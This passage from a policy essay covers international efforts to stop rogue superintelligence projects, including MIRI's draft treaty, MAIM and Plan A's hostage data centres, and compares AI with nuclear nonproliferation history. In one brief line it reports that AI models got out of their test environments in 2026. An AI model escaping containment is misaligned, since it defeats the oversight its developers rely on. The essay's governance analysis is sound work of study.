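MIRI's criticism of MAIM ended with advice to draw the red line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can watch. Seven months later, MIRI's draft agreement, which Abecassis co-wrote, did this by limiting training and keeping a register of chips. A state enforcing the draft would only have to show that a rival was running a large undeclared cluster, not decide whether the rival's AI had begun to improve itself.

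The draft would let members act against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they would have to try trade restrictions, sanctions and similar measures first. After that they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, but could not use the danger as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government.

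An obvious objection is that a state could gain by staying out. It would never have to admit inspectors, and it could keep training while the leaders stood still. Suppose a non-party has a sixteenth of the leaders' effective compute, cannot obtain more chips, and improves its methods threefold a year. It would reach the leaders' frozen level after:

ln 16 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years

With a hundredth of their compute, the non-party would need about four years, or much less if it could also keep buying chips.

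The case for joining rests largely on chips. If the few countries that control the chip supply joined, they could leave outsiders with an ageing stock of chips. Staying out would also give no protection from sabotage or attack, so most states would probably prefer to join. This pressure would work far less well on China, which makes some of its own chips and has nuclear weapons. If China stayed out, the members would have to threaten a rival much as under MAIM, though with a clearer red line. An enforcement plan can therefore make up for small states staying out, but not for the absence of either leading power.

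Weaker powers might not wait for an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A promise to share the benefits of AI safely might reassure such a country more than a threat would.

### Plan A and the hostage data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention that rivals could make MAIM more stable with joint off-switches. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would place data centres in Mongolia and Canada that work in much this way, since either side could shut down the other's by withholding an encrypted message.

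This would fix several of MAIM's weaknesses. Each side would have inspectors at the other's data centres, so neither would have to guess what was there. Neither would need an untested cyberweapon, and a government could act in time more easily by withholding its next message than by ordering an air strike. If the chips needed a new message every day, they would stop within a day of a refusal.

Tom Davidson's doubt that a government would choose to carry out the threat still applies. The threat also covers only declared chips, while a state would most likely cheat with hidden ones. Suppose a state is hiding 500,000 H100-equivalents, its rival learns that they exist, and each side then shuts down the other's declared compute. The hidden project would survive and might suddenly be the strongest AI project in the world. Carrying out the threat could therefore give the cheating state the lead,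 unless its rival had already located the hidden chips or kept a reserve of its own.

Plan A would also deliberately create a kind of dependence that governments now try to avoid. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that investments in foreign data centres may harden into dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse. Plan A needs this dependence, because a state that could easily bring its chips home would have little to fear. But other governments could exploit it too. Mongolia and Canada would each host most of a superpower's computing power, and any enemy of that superpower would know where to attack it.

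### How the target changes the response

| | State inside an agreement | State outside it | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| How others learn of the project | Inspections, chip records and intelligence | Mostly intelligence and satellite images | Its own government can demand records |
| Usual first pressure | Penalties the state accepted when it joined | Cutting off chips and trade | An order backed by the courts |
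| Grounds for using force | The state's own consent | Self-defence, which many would dispute | Police powers |
| Main obstacle | A veto, or withdrawal from the agreement | No promise to hold it to | A government that wants the company to succeed |

A company is by far the easiest target for its own government, which can seize chips, cut off the power or arrest the managers. Washington's order over Fable 5 in June 2026 took effect within hours. The government may still not notice in time, since the leading companies understand their technology better than regulators do, according to *The AI Balance of Power* by CFR, an American foreign policy think tank. CFR also describes how the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic after a dispute over the use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute shows that the state has plenty of power over an AI company, but the state was using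 that power to get fewer limits on AI, and a government with that aim is unlikely to shut a project down.

States are harder to stop, whether or not they have joined an agreement. Membership helps mostly at the start, when other governments need evidence and a legal basis for penalties. A member that ignores the penalties differs little from a non-member, and the outcome then depends on how many chips it already has and whether it can retaliate. A small state that depends on imported chips probably could not hold out for long. If the state has nuclear weapons and its own chip industry, other governments can realistically only slow the project or bargain.

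A foreign company backed by its government presents the same problem as a state. China has no lawful way to shut down an American developer, and Washington could well treat an attack on one as an attack on the United States. Beijing's safest course would be to take its evidence to the American government and ask it to intervene, perhaps through the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September.

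## How the spread of AI compares with the spread of nuclear weapons

Proposals to limit AI often borrow from the rules on nuclear weapons because those weapons spread far less than experts expected. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Nine states have them today. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, traces Kennedy's warning to a secret study from the Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight states that might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then. India tested a device in 1974, South Africa built six warheads and later took them apart, and the other four never built any. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on McNamara's list, also built nuclear weapons.

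American intelligence analysts had earlier underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build a nuclear weapon. A 1949 report put the first Soviet bomb most probably in mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from its spies inside the Manhattan Project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even security as tight as the bomb laboratory's would not stop key ideas from leaking to rival AI teams. Kennedy overestimated how many states would try to build nuclear weapons, but the misjudgement of the Soviet Union is the more worrying precedent, because a secret superintelligence project needs only one determined government.

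### Why so few states built the bomb

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted the temptation to make atomic weapons once it was able to. Like most forecasters of the time, he assumed that the obstacles were technical. Robichaud thinks most states capable of building the bomb weighed the costs and benefits, decided against it and kept to that decision. People still disagree about what persuaded them.

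The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known explanation for the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Four states have built their first bomb since it opened for signature in 1968 (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), and only North Korea had joined the treaty beforehand. But most of the states that joined early had no plans for a bomb, so they might not have built one anyway. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a "white picket fence". France and China stayed outside it until 1992, and exporters began to tighten their controls only around the time of India's test in 1974.

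Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche give more credit to pressure from the superpowers. Their September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval Politika also published in Russian, describes how South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes. The United States offered them protection and access to its markets, and threatened to end military support if they refused. By contrast, Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive, and Argentina and Brazil lost interest after they became democracies. Nonproliferation rules did little to stop states that badly wanted the bomb and could withstand pressure, such as India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

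Robichaud suspects that a shared norm matters more than any of these. Once leaders understood what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many stopped seeing it as a useful weapon, and whole regions declared themselves nuclear-free. This helps explain why so few states have reconsidered going without the bomb. It explains less well why South Korea and Taiwan first gave up their weapons programs, since both governments wanted a bomb until the United States stepped in.

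Alliances would be the easiest of these tools to reuse for AI. One proposal that Hatz reviews, "Chips for Peace", would have member states regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and together deny chips to states that stay out. Small and medium-sized states might accept such a bargain. But the superpowers were much better at restraining their allies than themselves. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union together had 57,000 nuclear weapons. The United States and China, the most likely builders of superintelligence, are in the position of those two superpowers, so Sweden's restraint is weak evidence of how they will behave.

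Promises made in exchange for restraint have also become less credible. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine handed over the Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil in return for economic help and security assurances. Russia gave Ukraine one of those assurances and later invaded it.

### Four programmes that stayed hidden

| Programme | Secret work began | Came to light | Years hidden | What exposed it |
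|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Defeat in war, a defector and inspectors with wide powers |
| Iran's uranium enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An exiled opposition group |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs taken inside the building |
| The Khan supply network | About 1987 | 2003 | 16 | Spies inside the network and the seizure of a cargo |

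Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre while secret work went on in other buildings there. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found more than 20. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count this discovery among the shocks that led to the Additional Protocol.

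An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz at a press conference in Washington in August 2002. Iran then admitted to the IAEA that it had been working on centrifuges since 1985. In Syria, satellite images showed a building in the desert but not what was in it. American officials explained in 2008 that photographs taken inside had established what it contained.

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them for Pakistan's programme. His network later sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. British and American intelligence had people inside it by about 2000 but kept watching. In October 2003 they had a ship bound for Libya diverted and found centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

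These cases provide a rough check on the rate of discovery assumed earlier for hidden AI projects, which was 11% a year. The four programmes stayed hidden for 48 years in total, so there was one discovery for every 12 years of hiding, or about 8% a year. At that rate, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 18 years, would have this chance of staying hidden throughout:

(1 − 1/12)¹⁸ ≈ 21%

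The earlier table gave 12%. For a project with 1.5 million, which would need about 7.5 years, the chance rises from 40% to about 52%.

Four famous cases are a poor sample, though. They leave out South Korea and Taiwan, whose programmes the United States noticed early, and including them would raise the rate of discovery. They also leave out secret programmes that succeeded, such as South Africa's. The world learned for certain that South Africa had built six warheads only when its president announced it in 1993, after they had been dismantled. Any programme that has never been discovered is missing from the sample too.

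Routine checks on declared material exposed none of the four cases. They did catch North Korea in 1992, when IAEA laboratories analysed samples of its plutonium and found that it had separated more batches than it admitted. Plutonium changes slowly after separation, so analysts can estimate from a sample when it was separated. An AI chip holds no such record unless its maker builds one in. The four cases suggest that informants and spies work better than routine checks, and current plans for verifying AI agreements also rely mostly on them.

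### What force achieved, and the setbacks of 2026

Israel bombed Syria's reactor in September 2007, and no replacement has come to light. Syria had only one such reactor and had needed North Korean help to build it. Israel had also bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, but Iraq began secret enrichment work after that strike. The work ended only when Iraq had lost a war and UN teams with the right to go almost anywhere destroyed the equipment they found. Panda and LaRoche's claim that Israeli strikes destroyed both countries' nuclear programmes therefore does not fit Iraq.

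In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the "significant quantity" that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. In the months after the strikes, inspectors could not confirm where the uranium was. Bombs can wreck a large enrichment plant, but a few trucks can carry the enriched uranium. An attacker who destroyed a data centre would have the same trouble with an AI model's weights, which are far easier to move than uranium.

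War with Iran resumed in 2026, but governments were still in dispute over its nuclear programme that May, nearly a year after the first strikes. That month the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty held their review conference, which takes place roughly every five years. It ended after four weeks without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The conference apparently failed because the United States insisted that the document mention Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

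Iran was only part of the trouble at the 2026 NPT Review Conference. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks about disarmament. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too gloomy, since the members still expressed general support for the treaty and IAEA inspections do not depend on the conference's documents. Elbahtimy also writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the members came remarkably close to a deal.

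More than half a century after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the states that renounced nuclear weapons still complain that the five recognised nuclear powers have not kept their promise to negotiate disarmament. An AI treaty that let the United States and China keep stronger models than anyone else would cause the same resentment from the start. MIRI's draft treaty would at least avoid that problem by putting the same limits on the two leading powers as on everyone else.

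### Nine features compared

The first three rows of this table compare chips with fissile material, the ingredient that inspectors count. The other six compare AI models with nuclear weapons. Many arguments about the analogy mix these two comparisons, which lead to quite different answers.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Advanced AI | Control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Chips from a few makers | Easier now, unknown later |
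| Visibility | A small centrifuge plant is hard to find | Frontier training needs a huge site | Easier for frontier training, harder for small runs and research |
| Speed | The material needed for a bomb hardly changes | The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling | Harder |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | A copy of the weights costs almost nothing | Much harder |
| Civilian use | Mostly electricity and medicine | Nearly every industry | Harder |
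| Private ownership | Governments own the weapons | Companies own the models | Unknown |
| Incentives | Most states gain little from a bomb | Almost everyone gains from AI | Harder for AI in general, unknown for superintelligence |
| Proof of success | A test explosion | No agreed test | Harder |
| Fear of use | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No comparable disaster | Harder so far |

### Chips and fissile material

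In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear rules as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They argue that chips don't meet this condition because the few firms that now dominate chipmaking will not do so for ever, smugglers already get round export controls, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), Klyman and Piliero are just as sceptical of the analogy overall, but they accept that a nuclear explosion and a large AI model both need physical inputs that few countries can produce.

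Klyman and Piliero have the stronger argument for the next few years, if the aim is to stop a rogue project from training a frontier model. Export controls can help despite smuggling. The Khan network got centrifuges past export controls for 16 years, but the controls still made building a bomb slower and more expensive. Horowitz and Kahn are right about the longer run, because China is working hard to replace foreign chips and nobody can say when it will succeed.

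Chips are also easier to count than fissile material. They are separate objects, and a factory can give each one a serial number. Plutonium passes through plants as solutions and powders, and some of it sticks to the pipes. The United States had strong reasons to keep careful records, but when its Energy Department published plutonium accounts in 2012, about 2.4 of the 112 tonnes the country had made or acquired since 1944 were unaccounted for. That is about 300 significant quantities of 8 kg each. The department mostly blamed errors in measurement and record-keeping.

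Finding hidden material is a different problem. Hatz reports the objection that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. But inspectors would mostly be looking for electricity use and heat, and on those a large AI project compares badly with an enrichment plant. The effort of enriching uranium has its own unit, the separative work unit. Making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a year takes about 5,000 of them. If an old type of centrifuge uses 200 kilowatt-hours for each, the plant draws on average:

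5,000 × 200 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 114 kilowatts

The 100,000-chip training run used as an example at the start would draw about 140 megawatts, more than a thousand times as much as a plant that makes one nuclear bomb a year. A frontier training run is therefore much harder to hide than such a plant.

The advantage disappears when the forbidden training run is small. The same 114 kilowatts would power about 80 H100s. At half their peak speed, these chips would take about five months to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft. Inspectors would find such a run about as hard to detect as secret centrifuges, and Iran's stayed hidden for 17 years.

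A given level of AI ability needs fewer chips each year, while a bomb needs roughly as much plutonium as it did decades ago. Even on the lowest estimates, the compute needed falls threefold a year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell that fast, the 8 kg that inspectors worry about today would be 33 grams in five years. Smuggled chips age, however, whereas a hidden stock of plutonium stays usable for decades.

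Inspectors therefore have to improve quickly, and in the nuclear field they have usually improved only after a shock. The Iraqi discovery led to the Additional Protocol, and the Khan affair led to closer analysis of trade and shipping records. Allison and Herzog built a simple model of this pattern. They score a state's ability to hide a nuclear programme, *P*, against the world's ability to find one, *D*, and track the difference:

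relative advantage = *P* − *D*

The starting values of 20 for concealment (*P*) and 50 for detection (*D*) reflect a view that finders now have the edge. Concealment then improves steadily, and AI speeds this up by supplying expertise that states used to lack, while detection improves in steps. With made-up numbers, suppose that *P* rises by 10 a year and *D* jumps by 15 every five years. The two are level after three years, the hider leads by 10 points after four, and the hider still leads by 5 after detection jumps in the fifth year.

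The starting scores are judgements, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast. They built the model for nuclear weapons, but the mechanism applies at least as well to AI, where methods improve every month and there is no inspectorate. They also expect AI to help states design and conceal nuclear programmes, though it may help inspectors spot them in satellite images and trade records too.

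Robichaud takes some comfort from how the nuclear rules tightened over about three decades, though it took several alarms. Weak first rules for AI could also be strengthened, but there would be much less time to do it.

### Models and weapons

The biggest difference is that AI models are much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Khan left the Netherlands with stolen designs in 1975, and Pakistan needed about a decade to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Libya bought centrifuge parts and even a weapon design from the network but never got an enrichment plant working. The designs were useless without material, machinery and people who knew how to run it. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only a few chips to run it. Klyman and Piliero add that people notice when reactors, fuel or scientists move between countries, but nobody can see a file being copied. Losing a frontier model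 through theft or open release is therefore closer to losing a finished bomb than a blueprint, except that whoever obtains the model can make as many copies as they have chips to run.

Klyman and Piliero also claim that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military use, because enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium have no peaceful purpose. This overstates the difference from AI, since France reprocesses spent fuel for its power stations and a state can lawfully come very close to building a bomb under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Still, inspectors can measure how far a batch of uranium has been enriched, and 90% is very hard to explain as reactor fuel. AI has no comparable measure, and the same model that helps a chemist find a medicine may help someone else make a nerve agent.

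AI also matters much more to the civilian economy than nuclear power does. Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Governments that gave up the bomb gave up a weapon they rarely needed, and often received help with reactors in exchange, whereas giving up AI would damage a country's whole economy. A plan to halt AI in general would therefore meet far more resistance than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Under a ban on superintelligence alone, governments could keep using existing models and would give up less. How much less depends on how valuable and how dangerous they think superintelligence would be.

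The political scientist Vipin Narang, whose work Allison and Herzog use, describes several strategies for pursuing a bomb, including *hedging* (building up abilities legally while putting off the decision to build one), *hiding* the effort, and *sprinting* openly. Hedging is the easiest way to prepare for superintelligence, because a state only has to let its companies grow. Robichaud thinks a state that cheats patiently can usually succeed in the nuclear field too, and that Iran might already have a bomb if it had not started weapons work too early. An AI agreement that allows large stocks of chips would let every major power hedge.

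Private ownership could make the spread of AI either harder or easier to control than the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments built the bomb and kept it, but in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Companies want to sell what they make, and they press governments for lighter rules. But they also have to obey their governments, as the order over Fable 5 showed, and their sites are much easier to inspect than a weapons laboratory. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares an American president's power to order a nuclear launch alone with the power of an AI company's head to decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Polls show that most Americans dislike the president's sole authority, and some nuclear powers require more than one person to decide.

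A state can prove that it has nuclear weapons by testing one, and other states' seismographs will usually detect the explosion. Tests are not strictly necessary. The design used at Hiroshima had never been tested, and South Africa never tested its warheads. But everyone knew what would count as success. Nobody has an equivalent standard for superintelligence, so a government might think its rival had succeeded when it had not, or the reverse.

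The fear of nuclear war rests on photographs and survivors' accounts. Panda and LaRoche doubt that AI's dangers will move the public in the same way before a disaster. They note that models got out of their test environments in 2026, but that the meaning of these incidents is disputed and they have not yet caused large-scale harm. They warn that the world cannot wait for an AI Hiroshima.

Even the record of not using nuclear weapons is less reassuring than it looks. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and American fighters armed with nuclear missiles flew to protect a spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Panda and LaRoche think luck played a large part in avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War.

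In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The AI Trilemma*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby suggests that a rival catching up in AI might make the world safer. The United States dropped the only atomic bombs ever used in war while it had a monopoly, and he argues that nobody dared to use them once others could retaliate. The argument has some force for governments' military use of AI, but it doesn't apply to criminals or to a system that its makers have lost control of. The US monopoly also lasted only four years, which is a very small sample.

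### Whether the analogy helps

Horowitz and Kahn would drop the nuclear comparison. Their strongest argument is that even an old, crude bomb transforms a state's position, while AI's value rises gradually with quality. A country with a model six months behind the frontier still has most of the benefit. They would rather govern AI through existing regulators and through bodies that set common standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union.

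This argument is persuasive for the AI that people use now. But Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might have a binary effect by giving its creator a lasting advantage, a possibility they set aside as ambiguous and unproven. The case for anything like nuclear inspections for AI depends largely on whether one takes that possibility seriously, because aviation standards offer no way to stop a project from reaching superintelligence first.

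Gibbons worries more about comparing AI with the Manhattan Project than about comparing it with nuclear treaties. In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the competition in AI "Manhattan Project 2". People who make that comparison usually want to win a race, while those who compare AI with the Non-Proliferation Treaty usually want restraint. A race leaves the American government very little of the time and space that Gibbons wants it to have to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

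Hatz defends the analogy, arguing that it can be useful even where the technologies differ. Nuclear history supplies ideas such as deterrence and stability, makes bold proposals thinkable, and shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it because, according to one work in Hatz's review, it believed the plan would lock in the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

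If that reading is right, the conditions for a treaty on superintelligence are not yet in place. China's complaints about exclusive clubs and export controls sound much like the Soviet objection of 1946, and Trump does not talk like a leader who feels vulnerable to China's AI. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) argues for moving quickly to a détente based on AI arms control, using the races of the late 1950s and early 1960s as its model. That history is less encouraging than the proposal suggests, because Washington and Moscow did not sign their first major limit on nuclear arms, the partial test ban, until the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

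Klyman and Piliero look for models outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some of them suit rogue projects well. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and a similar rule for AI would stop a government from disowning a dangerous project on its territory. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 requires American and Soviet (now Russian) ships to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero would adapt this to require notice of large training runs. The United States also shared with the Soviet Union the idea of the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents unauthorised use of a warhead. Methods for keeping AI under control would be worth sharing with a rival for the same reason.

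The most practical lesson from nuclear arms control may be to prepare early. Panda and James McKeon advise researchers to develop verification methods now, even though a political opening seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between nuclear and AI experts. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion on its territory, to settle a long argument over whether anyone could verify a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. They had signed the treaty in 1974, and it came into force in 1990. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, a 16-year delay would cut the compute needed for a given ability about 43 million-fold.
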